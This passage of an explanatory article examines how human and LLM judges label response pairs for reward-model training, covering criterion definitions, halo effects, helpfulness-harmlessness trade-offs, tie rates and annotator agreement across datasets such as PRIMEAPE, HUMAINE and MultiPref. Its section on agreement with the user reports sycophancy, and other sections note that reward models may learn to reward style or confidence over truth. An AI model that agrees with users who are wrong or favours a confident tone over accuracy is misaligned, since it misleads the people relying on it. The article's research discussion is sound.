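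Choosing the criteria was itself difficult. On the kinds of requests the evaluator had trained on, about 75% of the criteria it chose were on the students' lists, and it found about 72% of the criteria on those lists. The figures for GPT-4o, which hadn't trained on the lists, were 63% and 38%. On 108 requests of other kinds, human judges preferred GPT-4o's choice of criteria 48% of the time, so the specialised evaluator had almost no advantage. The evaluator's verdicts on single criteria were also less accurate (76%) than its overall verdicts (82%).

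Tailored lists can have gaps. The ones for casual conversation and social media posts don't include accuracy, so a post with an invented statistic could win on every criterion unless someone treated the invention as harmful. The lists can also count one fault several times. The medical advice list has separate entries for completeness, coverage and "multiple aspects", and an answer that omits side effects could lose on all three. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluator needs to handle overlapping criteria better.

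The best choice depends on what the labels are for. A few broad criteria are quick to apply, and every pair gets a label on each, which suits a benchmark that compares judges across seven languages. However, annotators have to decide for themselves what each criterion covers. Narrow error types suit a team that wants to find and fix a model's particular faults, if it can collect the extra labels and keep the list up to date. Criteria chosen per request give a better picture of a single answer, but averages across requests are hard to interpret because the criteria, and even the meaning of a word like "harmlessness", change from one request to the next.

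### How much detail a definition needs

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG is natural language generation), tested whether better definitions keep criteria distinct. They read about 300 papers and found two common faults in the definitions. Some were clear but conflicted with other papers' definitions of the same word, as with "relevance" above. Others were too vague to apply, such as fluency defined as the "quality of individual sentences". The researchers then wrote their own definitions of eleven criteria and arranged them in a hierarchy, in which faithfulness to a source, for example, covers both contradictions and unsupported additions.

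Researchers tested the definitions by damaging good summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data in eighteen ways. Each kind of damage was supposed to affect one criterion and any broader criteria that include it. For instance, misspellings should lower grammaticality and fluency, but not faithfulness. Altering a summary to say that Josh wants to buy a smartphone instead of a tablet changes the facts without affecting the grammar.

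Forty annotators judged a sample of the texts, with four judgements per item, using definitions of varying detail. The least detailed definition of fluency was "whether the target is fluent", while the detailed version listed faults such as misspellings, wrong tenses, duplication and unfamiliar phrases. Annotators agreed more with each other and with the researchers' expectations as the definitions became more detailed, and they matched those expectations 94.4% of the time with the detailed version. Since the expectations came from the researchers' own hierarchy, the match shows that annotators understood the intended boundaries, which might still not be the best ones.

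Annotators overlooked repetition even though the definition of fluency explicitly mentioned it. The researchers talked to the annotators and found that repetition is so common that people easily ignore it.

More detailed definitions of the criteria hardly helped the language models. GPT-3.5 gave marks out of five, and when the researchers inserted a fact that conflicted with the source, its mark for non-contradiction fell by 3.68 points, as it should have. But its marks for fluency and grammaticality also fell, by 2.80 and 2.78 points, although the sentences were still well formed. Changing the order of sentences should have damaged coherence, but it lowered the coherence mark by only 0.15 points. The pattern was much the same with short definitions, long ones or none. GPT-4's marks responded more to relevant damage, but also more to irrelevant damage. Explicit instructions to consider only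 the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently.

Those two models are long out of date, but newer ones have shown the same confusion. In 2025, Pugachev and colleagues had GigaChat Max, the strongest of their eight LLM judges, rank the six Russian-language models. Under the Elo method, it put the same Llama 2 model first overall and on every error type except relevance, whereas the human verdicts had split the first places among four models. People make a similar mistake, known as the halo effect, but in the 2024 study good definitions reduced their confusion much more than the models'.

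Hu and colleagues studied texts that can be checked against a source and left out more subjective qualities, so their results apply only indirectly to a chatbot's naturalness or to overall quality. The results still suggest that a definition for human annotators should list the faults that count and where to record the others. For truthfulness, it might read: "Choose the response with fewer or less serious factual errors. Ignore how much information it gives, which belongs under relevance. If neither response contains an error, or there is nothing to check, choose a tie." The training examples should also include faults that people tend to overlook, such as repetition, so that a reviewer can see who misses them. A careful definition isn't enough evidence that an LLM judge will keep the criteria separate. It is safer to damage one quality of a text at a time, as Hu and colleagues did, and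 check that only the expected verdicts change.

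## Trade-offs that a single verdict hides

The case for labelling each criterion separately assumes that an overall verdict mixes qualities that can't be separated afterwards, and that annotators can judge those qualities separately when asked about them one at a time. There is good evidence that overall verdicts mix qualities. It is much less certain that annotators can judge them separately, especially when one of the responses sounds confident.

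### Two invented pairs

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest in the loft. Response A is "Wasps can sting, so take care and consider your options before you do anything." Response B is "Go up after dark in thick clothing and gloves, puff wasp powder into the entrance of the nest, and keep out of the loft for a day." A is safe but nearly useless. B gives the user a method, but someone who follows it could still get badly stung.

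Another user asks why the sky is blue. Response A is "The sky takes its colour from the oceans, which reflect blue light back up into the air." Response B is "Sky is blue because air it scatters the blue light more than the red." Response A reads more naturally, but only Response B is correct.

A careful annotator might record these verdicts:

| Criterion | Wasps' nest | Blue sky |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | B | Tie |
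| Naturalness | Tie | A |
| Truthfulness | Tie | B |
| Safety | A | Tie |
| Overall quality | B | B |

Both pairs contain a criterion conflict, meaning that A wins on one specific criterion and B on another. The overall verdict is B each time, but for unrelated reasons. The annotator decided that useful advice was worth some risk in the wasp pair, and that a correct answer was worth some bad grammar in the sky pair. This difference is lost if only the bottom row is kept, because the label there is the same for both pairs.

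Two annotators can choose the same label for contradictory reasons. In the wasp example, the first annotator chose B in spite of the danger. A second might choose B as the safer response because it mentions gloves and thick clothing, whereas A could leave the user to climb into the loft unprepared. Similarly, Li and Chaturvedi (2026) point out in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* that a fluent summary with factual errors can get the same overall score as an accurate one with language errors.

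### Why a reward model cannot recover the reason

A toy reward model makes the problem concrete. Suppose it scores a response by its naturalness n and its truthfulness t, each with a weight that training has to find:

r = w₁ × n + w₂ × t

Now suppose that in every training pair the winner is one point better on both qualities. The two scores then differ by w₁ + w₂. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only that difference, so any weights with the same sum fit the labels equally well. They give very different answers for the sky pair, where A is one point more natural and B is one point more truthful:

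| Weight on naturalness | Weight on truthfulness | Predicted chance that the winner of a training pair wins | Predicted chance that the false sky answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

The training labels give no reason to prefer one row over another. A real reward model works from the text rather than from two numbers, which probably makes the problem worse, because the text shows how well a response is written but often not whether it is true.

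If annotators saw many pairs like the one about the sky, where one response is more accurate and the other has better style, and nearly always chose the accurate one, their overall verdicts alone would teach the model to put truth first. A single verdict is not enough when such pairs are rare, or when annotators disagree about whether truth or style matters more.

Separate labels don't automatically solve this problem. If the more natural response were also the more truthful one in every pair, a model trained on the truthfulness labels could still learn to reward style. But separate labels let researchers find pairs in which one response is more natural and the other is more truthful, and then collect more of them. In those pairs, the truthfulness label also identifies the more truthful response, whatever the annotator thought of its grammar.

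### Helpfulness and harmlessness in separate data

Researchers at Anthropic met this problem early, with the two qualities in the wasps example. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they collected two sets of comparisons instead of asking for a single verdict on both qualities. In one task, crowd workers asked a model for help, such as answering questions or editing documents, and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help robbing a bank, and chose the more harmful response. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

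Reward models that had learned mainly helpfulness or mainly harmlessness did "much worse than chance" on the other quality. A model whose scores were unrelated to harm would pick the less harmful response about half the time. A model that does much worse must consistently prefer the more harmful response, presumably because it rates a workable plan for a robbery as very helpful. A model that has learned only to avoid harm favours replies that don't meet the user's needs.

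When the researchers mixed the two sets, however, a single reward model learned to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness. Larger models did better on both kinds of comparison and were less sensitive to the exact proportions of the mixture. An assistant trained with the mixed data stayed very helpful and became much less harmful than one trained for helpfulness alone. This supports using a single score. A reward model reads the instruction as well as the response, so it can learn to put safety first when the request is about a robbery and usefulness first when it is about a cover letter. It could do so here because the researchers had deliberately collected plenty of both kinds of comparison.

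Their method still doesn't show how anyone trades one quality against the other, because no worker gave both verdicts on the same pair. For the wasps' nest, the data would record either which response was more helpful or which was more harmful. The tasks also steered the conversations, towards good answers when workers chose the better response at each turn and deeper into bad ones when they chose the worse. The harmlessness data therefore covered bad behaviour thoroughly, but the researchers thought it was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

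They largely set honesty aside because they thought methods other than human feedback might teach it better. They said their work differed from OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), another model trained on human comparisons, because its developers did not train it for harmlessness or explore the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Factual errors in well-written answers

Researchers can plant factual errors in responses to measure how much a false claim lowers the overall verdict. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions that need no special expertise. Some were correct, some contained one or several factual errors, and some imitated a learner of English who makes spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in versions of about 50 and about 100 words. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited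 those that lacked the intended faults.

Some of the planted errors were glaring. In response to a question about dealing with stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The answer with grammar mistakes gave sensible advice about exercise, sleep and healthy food in broken English.

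Pairing all the versions in both orders gave 5,280 comparisons. A crowd of 377 workers judged them, each choosing the better answer or a tie. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200. From these choices the researchers computed Elo ratings. Subtracting each rating from that of the correct 100-word answer shows what each fault cost:

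| Fault | Points lost with the crowd | Points lost with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar mistakes | 76 | 54 |
| About three major factual errors | 66 | 270 |
| Half the length, no errors | 121 | 133 |

The crowd penalised major factual errors slightly less than bad grammar and about half as much as brevity. Based on the ratings, the crowd would prefer the long answer with major errors to the short correct one 58% of the time, if a tie counts as half a win. The experts would choose the short correct answer 69% of the time.

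Carelessness explains part of this. The crowd workers could submit a verdict after 20 seconds, and random clicking pulls all the ratings together. Because the crowd's ratings do lie close together, the table is better evidence that false claims had little effect on them than that good grammar had a large one. The experts spent about two minutes on each pair. Their ratings are less precise, because some versions appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons, but a gap of 270 points is hard to dismiss.

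Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, reached a similar result with errors that models had made on their own. They gathered 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) from four models and human writers. One group of crowd workers checked each text for ten types of error. A different group gave each text an overall mark from 1 to 5, by its own standards. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how far the overall mark falls when a given type of error is present.

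Refusing a reasonable request lowered the mark most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the source text also lowered it, but by much less. The four rarest error types had no measurable effect, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, which is too few to show that people don't mind them. Harmful content was one of the four, and it was rare because the tasks gave the models little opportunity to produce it.

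The findings about people are still relevant, even though the models in both studies are long out of date and the best current ones make fewer mistakes that a reader would notice. This is because a reader who overlooks ten cups of coffee a day is unlikely to catch a wrong date in an otherwise excellent answer.

### Agreement with the user

Sometimes the user makes the false claim and the model agrees with it, which researchers call sycophancy. A common explanation is that annotators prefer responses that agree with the user, so models learn to agree. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked for this preference in three existing sets of human comparisons. An LLM graded how far each response agreed with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit approval. The researchers then compared how often annotators preferred the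 more agreeable response with how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

In Anthropic's data, crowd workers chose the more helpful response in each pair. The response they chose was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares models, but only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study differences in values, with annotators in five countries.

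Much of this agreement was justified, because a model ought to agree with a user who is right. When users made a valid factual claim, annotators favoured the more agreeable response by 14.5 points in Anthropic's data and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Invalid claims are more revealing, and the datasets differed on them. When a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the usual explanation is too simple, and that the effect depends on who the annotators are, what they see and what researchers ask them to judge.

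They also describe a less obvious danger. If most users in a dataset are right, annotators may reward agreement "for the right reason", but the model may still learn that agreement itself earns a high score. The winning responses both agree with the user and are correct, so the labels can't show which quality made them win. The toy reward model had the same problem with naturalness.

Separate truthfulness verdicts should help here by identifying the pairs in which the agreeable response is the false one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this. They propose recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the data before training, so that it doesn't reward agreement where the user needs correcting. Their figures depend on the LLM grader, which matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. Two other LLM graders found gaps in the same direction.

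### Asking about truth separately

Asking about accuracy separately may not help when overall verdicts give too little weight to errors. Wu and Aji asked annotators which answer was more accurate, which was more helpful and which used better language, but there is no sign that this made crowd annotators check accuracy. On accuracy alone, short correct answers had a rating of 963 and short answers with major errors had 955, so the correct answer would win 51% of the time. The gap was 33 points when the crowd gave a single overall verdict, though the change may be noise.

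The experts' accuracy ratings were close to their overall ones, which suggests that they had already been putting accuracy first. GPT-4 was the judge that improved. When asked for an overall verdict, it rated long answers with several minor errors at 1206 and short correct ones at 1096, but when asked only about accuracy, it rated the answers with errors at 993 and the correct ones at 1158. This suggests that a separate question helps only judges who are able and willing to check the facts but have been giving other qualities too much weight.

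Even people who mean to check can be misled by tone. Hosking and colleagues showed this by adding hidden instructions that made models write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it well. Crowd workers then marked whether each response contained a factual error, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a subset of about 300 responses themselves, as an estimate of the true error rate. Leaving out refusals, the results were:

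| Style of the responses | Responses with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported fewer errors in the kinds of response that contained more. The assertive responses contained the most errors, but workers reported the fewest in them, about one for every eleven that the researchers found. In the cautious responses, workers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did.

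The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims and were presumably easier to check. The researchers also knew what they were testing, so they were not neutral. Both facts complicate the comparison, but neither readily explains why workers reported more errors in cautious responses than in normal ones, while the researchers found fewer.

The workers in this experiment answered a separate question about truth, as annotators do in the five-criterion scheme, but the tone of a response still affected their answers. More assertive responses also got better overall marks (a correlation of 0.68), so a reward model trained on either kind of label could learn to reward confidence. Hosking and colleagues saw a hint of this in Llama 2, which sounded more assertive than other models whose responses got similar marks. They call the evidence preliminary because the models differed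 in more than their use of human feedback.

### The halo effect

Confident wording is one source of the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality, or of the whole response, affects their rating of another quality.

Hosking and colleagues found signs of this in a test meant to catch inattentive workers. They showed some responses next to the wrong request, so that a good product description might appear as the answer to a question about something else. Workers had been told that correct but irrelevant information should still pass on factuality, but they marked the misplaced responses down for factual errors and for contradicting themselves. The researchers suspect that people form a quick opinion of the whole response and then expect to find other faults in it.

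The effect was not uniform, as misplaced responses were not marked down for repetition, refusal or formatting. Repetition and refusal are easy to see, whereas a factual error takes effort to find, so first impressions may matter most for the criteria that are hardest to check. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that some workers took "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this question". Clearer definitions would fix that misunderstanding but would not remove a halo effect.

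Correlated verdicts alone don't prove a halo effect, because good qualities often go together. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), people compared tutoring conversations on four measures. Their scores on these measures tended to rise and fall together, and the researchers could not say whether the measures overlapped by definition or only in the raters' minds. The misplaced responses are stronger evidence of a halo effect because the facts in them stayed the same and only the request changed.

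Language models show similar effects. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), researchers asked a language model to rate business models. Adding a line that said a famous investor or entrepreneur backed the idea shifted the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points. Li and Chaturvedi measured how much one criterion affects an LLM judge's scores on another. They separated texts that human raters had scored similarly on every criterion from texts with one score out of line with the rest. A judge that scores each criterion independently should do equally well on both groups, but most of the judges they tested did markedly worse on the second.

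A program that split a summary into single claims and checked each against the source avoided the problem, and its accuracy hardly differed between the two groups. A person could do the same by listing each response's claims and looking them up before deciding which response is more truthful. This would take longer, but the person would rely less on a general impression.

The order of the questions also matters. Hosking and colleagues had some workers check for specific errors before giving an overall mark, and others give only the overall mark. The first group's marks followed the errors more closely in almost every case. Annotators in the five-criterion scheme also answer the overall question last, which may help if the earlier questions remind them of an error they would have forgotten. But they probably give the listed criteria more weight in their overall verdicts than an ordinary user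 would.

PRIMEAPE's annotators should be less vulnerable than crowdworkers. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained annotators as partial remedies, and the Toloka team had all three. The team also had 12 minutes for each pair, whereas Hosking and colleagues' pay rates imply that a typical worker took less than three minutes to check two responses for errors.

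Still, a halo effect could explain why the annotator who disliked the longer response in the Canberra pair for its length also found a factual error in it that wasn't there. A simple mistake about a date could also explain it. A direct test would be to give one group of annotators all five questions and another group only the truthfulness question, on the same pairs. If the truthfulness verdicts differed between the groups, the other questions would be influencing them.

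### How often the criteria conflict

Mikhailov and colleagues found that 225 of PRIMEAPE's 2,205 pairs (10.2%) had a criterion conflict like those in the invented examples above.

The figure looks low partly because many pairs can't contain a conflict. A conflict requires a winner on at least two specific criteria, and ties are common. Annotators chose a winner on an average of only 1.5 of the four criteria, so at most about three quarters of the pairs had a winner on two or more. Among those pairs, the conflict rate is at least 13%.

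The published distributions show how often A, B or a tie occurred on each criterion in each language, but not which criteria conflicted within a pair. Annotators chose a winner on safety in only 5.4% of pairs, or about 119, so safety can be involved in at most that many of the 225 conflicts. At least 106 conflicts must therefore be among relevance, naturalness and truthfulness alone. Some are presumably like the sky pair, where a natural response is false, and others may pair a complete answer with a more human-sounding one. The labels are public, so anyone can count how often each combination occurs.

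The true rate of conflicts could be higher or lower than 10.2%. A halo effect would hide conflicts, because annotators who prefer response A overall tend to find reasons to prefer it on every criterion. Mistakes would create false conflicts. If an annotator misreads a date and prefers B on truthfulness but A on the other criteria, the pair counts as a conflict even though the responses contain no real trade-off. With one annotator per pair, there is no way to tell which error is more common.

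An overall verdict also leaves out information when the criteria don't conflict. If response A wins one pair because it is more truthful and another because it is more natural, with ties on every other criterion, both pairs get the same overall label. A researcher needs the separate verdicts to tell them apart.

PRIMEAPE is of little use for studying the conflict between safety and usefulness because its rules exclude refusals, though a vague reply like the one about the wasps could remain. In Hosking and colleagues' study, refusals lowered overall marks more than any other fault, so the rules remove responses that users seem to feel strongly about. To study the trade-off, researchers would need to keep refusals and include more requests that could lead to harm, as Anthropic did in 2022, but judge every pair on both helpfulness and safety.

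## Ties and disagreement, criterion by criterion

Conflicts between criteria are uncommon in PRIMEAPE, partly because annotators often called a tie. Mikhailov and colleagues counted ties in 94.6% of the verdicts on safety but only 13.8% of those on overall quality, with the other three criteria in between. Frequent ties limit how much a researcher can learn from a label and complicate measuring whether two annotators agree.

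### How much a label can tell a researcher

Information theory measures the content of a label in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If nearly every answer is the same, hearing one more adds very little. Suppose a share t of the labels are ties and the rest split evenly between A and B. The average information per label is then:

H = −t × log₂(t) − (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t) / 2)

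For safety, t is 0.946, which gives 0.946 × 0.080 + 0.054 × 5.21 = 0.36 bits. The highest possible value is 1.58 bits, when A, B and a tie are equally common. The same calculation for all five criteria gives:

| Criterion | Ties | Bits per label | Labels collected for each winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 94.6% | 0.36 | 18.5 |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% | 1.13 | 3.6 |
| Relevance | 42.7% | 1.56 | 1.7 |
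| Naturalness | 38.4% | 1.58 | 1.6 |
| Overall quality | 13.8% | 1.44 | 1.2 |

The even split is a simplification. Leaving ties aside, annotators chose A in 58% to 64% of cases on every criterion except safety, but correcting for this lowers the overall figure by at most 0.05 bits.

At $1 per verdict, finding a winner cost about $18.50 on safety and about $1.16 on overall quality. Annotators also had to explain their ties, and their explanations for safety ties came to roughly 40,000 words.

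A naturalness label carries slightly more information than an overall label, even though it has a winner less often, because ties on naturalness are harder to predict. But a standard reward model learns only from labels with a winner, so the last column is the better guide for training. The bits are also only an upper limit on useful information, since an annotator who clicked at random would produce 1.58 bits per label that contain nothing about the responses.

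### Choosing instructions that separate the responses

The safety ties show that these models rarely differed in harmfulness on everyday requests, such as those about polar bears and shirt buttons. But such requests are a poor source of training data for safety. If a team chose instructions on which half the pairs had a safer response, each label would carry 1.5 bits, about four times as much as it does now, and 100 labels would identify a safer response in 50 pairs instead of five.

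For safety, the team could use instructions where a careless answer could hurt someone, such as questions about mixing cleaning products or stopping a medicine. For truthfulness, the team could drop poems and imaginary histories and use questions that have checkable answers and that the models often get wrong.

If a project selects instructions this way, the tie rate no longer estimates how often ordinary users would encounter a difference in safety. A project that needs both that estimate and the training data should collect two sets and report them separately.

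### Ties in seven languages

The averages hide large differences between languages:

| Language | Relevance | Naturalness | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.4% | 46.5% | 85.7% | 96.0% | 13.8% |
| French | 4.9% | 95.1% | 89.3% | 99.0% | 4.9% |
| Spanish | 29.1% | 12.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 5.8% |
| Norwegian | 64.9% | 24.7% | 69.0% | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Hindi | 9.5% | 2.5% | 46.0% | 85.5% | 2.0% |
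| Urdu | 41.5% | 41.0% | 43.5% | 99.0% | 33.5% |
| Yoruba | 23.0% | 15.5% | 28.0% | 92.5% | 16.5% |

Either the responses or the annotators could be responsible. The six translated sets are the easiest to compare because they share instructions and response models.

The annotators seem to be the main cause of the difference in tie rates on naturalness. French annotators called a tie on 98 of 103 pairs, and Spanish annotators on only 11 of 86. It's hard to believe that the same five models wrote uniformly natural French and very uneven Spanish. More likely, the French annotators treated any fluent text as natural and recorded their preferences under relevance, where they almost always picked a winner and wrote twice as much.

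Hindi and Urdu make an even better comparison because they are closely related and annotators kept all 200 pairs in each. Truthfulness ties were almost equally common, at 46.0% in Hindi and 43.5% in Urdu. On naturalness and overall quality, though, Hindi annotators nearly always chose a winner, while Urdu annotators called a tie on 41.0% and 33.5% of pairs, respectively. Annotators could look up the facts to judge truthfulness, but on the other two criteria they had to decide how small a difference was worth recording.

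The truthfulness ties probably reflect the responses to some extent. Yoruba has the fewest, at 28.0%, and models have much less Yoruba text to learn from, so they may make more factual errors in it. Spanish annotators found a more truthful response in only one of 86 pairs, but they had already rejected more than half of their pairs, perhaps including those with disputed facts. Having a second annotator relabel some pairs in each language would help show how much the ties depend on the responses and how much on the annotator.

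### Ties among ordinary users

HUMAINE, a much larger project, has a similar gap between safety and overall quality. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) ran it at Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, and describe it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They collected 119,890 judgements from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, who compared 28 models. They recruited by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and weighted the results to match census data.

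Each participant chose a topic and talked to two anonymous models side by side, with every message going to both. After at least three turns, the participant picked a model or a tie on each of these questions:

- Core task performance and reasoning: how well the model did the task and how sound its reasoning was.
- Communication style and presentation: its language, tone, personality and level of detail.
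- Interaction fluidity and adaptiveness: how smoothly it followed the conversation.
- Trust, ethics and safety: how reliable, transparent, ethical and safe it was.
- Overall winner.

The researchers derived the first four criteria from a pilot study using factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together.

Participants called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations give people little chance to judge safety. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information. The researchers recommend dedicated scenarios, such as requests for advice in high-stakes situations, which agrees with the argument above for choosing instructions by criterion. The 65% tie rate is lower than PRIMEAPE's 94.6%,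 perhaps because participants could also choose a winner for being more reliable or open, not only for being less harmful.

Overall ties rose from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those over 55. Ties on task performance rose from 32% to 39%, while ties on communication style stayed between 17% and 20% in every age group. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among young Americans but tenth among older Britons. The models date from around 2025, so the rankings are out of date, but the differences between groups may persist.

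Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, an update with data to June 2026, covers 51 models and 23,707 people and finds a smaller role for demographics. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of how individuals judged. The two results are compatible, because a slight tendency in each person's choices, averaged over thousands of people, can move a model several places when its neighbours have nearly the same score, even though a person's age barely helps predict their next vote.

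A participant's past behaviour was a better guide. It roughly doubled the information available for predicting whether they would choose a winner or call a tie, but hardly helped to predict which model they would choose. Prolific concludes that people "largely agree on what's better when they commit, and differ in whether they commit."

The first half of that claim needs a caveat, because HUMAINE can't measure agreement directly. Every participant had a different conversation, so no two people judged the same responses. HUMAINE's predictors used features of the conversation and identified the winner correctly about 66% of the time. Prolific acknowledges that the other 34% could reflect real preferences that the features missed or people's inconsistency.

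The update also groups 48,864 votes with an overall winner by how far the four specific answers agreed with that result. In about 42% of these votes, nearly all the answers favoured the winner. In another 41%, some answers favoured the winner and the rest were ties. In the remaining 17%, at least one answer favoured the losing model.

A single factor accounted for 65% of the variation in the five answers, which Prolific attributes to a halo effect. A share of variation is a different quantity from a share of correct predictions and doesn't set a ceiling on it, although Prolific says the match between the 65% and the 66% prediction limit is "probably not a coincidence".

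### A formula with room for ties

The Bradley-Terry formula has only two outcomes, so researchers who use it must drop ties or count each as half a win. The statistician Roger Davidson added a third outcome in 1970, and Petrova and colleagues use his extension:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z, where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

Here η (eta) is A's advantage over B, and ν (nu) describes how readily people call a tie on the criterion. Leaving ties aside, A's chance of winning is σ(2η), so η is half the difference between their Bradley-Terry scores. In the earlier example, where the scores were 1.5 and 0.5, η is 0.5.

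If ν is 0.222, two equal responses tie 10% of the time. If ν is 3.714, they tie 65% of the time. With η = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Outcome | ν = 0.222 | ν = 3.714 |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 67% | 28% |
| Tie | 9% | 62% |
| B wins | 24% | 10% |

In both columns, A wins 73% of the comparisons that have a winner, as in the original formula. But on a leaderboard with one point for a win and half a point for a tie, A would score 0.71 points per comparison in the first case and 0.59 in the second. The same advantage looks smaller on a criterion with many ties, so gaps in points on safety can't be compared with gaps on overall quality, although the estimates of η can be.

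Under the formula, every tie counts as evidence that the two responses are close. A tie on the truthfulness of two poems, which contain no facts to check, pulls their scores together as much as a tie between two equally accurate histories. HUMAINE's version also uses one ν per question for all participants, although the update found that some people call ties much more readily than others. Ties from those people therefore make the models look more alike.

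### Correcting agreement for chance

Neither the bits nor the formula shows whether another person would have given the same label. PRIMEAPE has one annotator per pair, so its inter-annotator agreement is unknown. Even if it were known, high tie rates would make it hard to interpret. Two people who labelled safety without reading the responses, each marking 94.6% of pairs as ties at random, would still agree on about 90% of pairs.

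Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If the two annotators agreed on 95% of the safety labels, kappa would be (0.95 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) = 0.52. This is only moderate agreement, because most of the matching labels would be ties that could be expected by chance.

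Kappa can look alarmingly low for the same reason. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should use what it remembers of a user's preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of their answers to one question. The agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. Both annotators gave the usual answer almost every time, so the low kappa came from their disagreement on the few exceptions, not from carelessness.

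For safety, researchers should report both figures and the number of pairs in which at least one annotator chose a winner. A second opinion on 200 random PRIMEAPE pairs would cost about $1,000, but only about 11 of those pairs would have a safety winner in the existing labels, so the sample should include extra pairs that have one.

### Four people on the same pair

MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 response pairs, allows the comparison that PRIMEAPE and HUMAINE don't. Two crowd workers and two experts compared each pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) says they independently judged helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference.

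The annotators often disagreed about the overall winner. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, call a pair divided if its annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of pairs were divided in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each response for helpfulness. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

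*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts on a MultiPref pair also disagreed, 50.1% of the time. If PRIMEAPE's annotators were no more consistent, a second annotator would have chosen a different overall label for about half of the pairs. The PRIMEAPE annotators' training and detailed guidelines may well have made them more consistent, but nobody has measured this.

Jha also compared the experts with the crowd workers on the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%, so in most of the differences one group had called a tie. Pairs on which each group agreed internally are probably easier, so the two groups are likely to disagree more often on the rest.

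Across all 10,461 pairs, how often the groups picked opposite winners depended on how Jha resolved splits within a group. The rate was 2.5% when every split counted as a tie, and 29.8% under a rule that always favoured A over B, and B over a tie. A published "majority label" from two annotators may therefore depend as much on the rule for resolving splits as on the annotators' judgments.

Both groups still ranked the six models identically. But Jha calculates that switching groups would change the ranking of ten evenly spaced models 86% of the time, and of twenty almost always. Disagreements can cancel out in a ranking of a few well-separated models, but they remain in the individual pairs used to train a reward model.

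### Whether people differ on the criteria or on their weights

Two annotators may disagree overall because they judge the criteria differently, or because they judge them alike but weigh them differently. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, using MultiPref's separate scores for each criterion. They applied the rule that a response wins if it is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. The rule contradicted an annotator's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when applied to that annotator's own scores, and in 28.8% when applied to the average scores of the other annotators on the same pair. Using one other annotator's scores instead of an average gave a similar increase.

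On these pairs, most of the overall disagreement was therefore already present in the verdicts on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Asking about each criterion separately had not given the annotators a common set of judgments to weigh when they compared the responses overall.

The result has two limits. The rule picks a winner only when the criteria don't conflict, so the comparison leaves out the pairs where different weights would matter most. A halo effect would also produce this pattern. Annotators who choose a favourite first and then score the criteria to match will almost never contradict their overall choice, and their criterion scores will differ from those of annotators who chose the other response.

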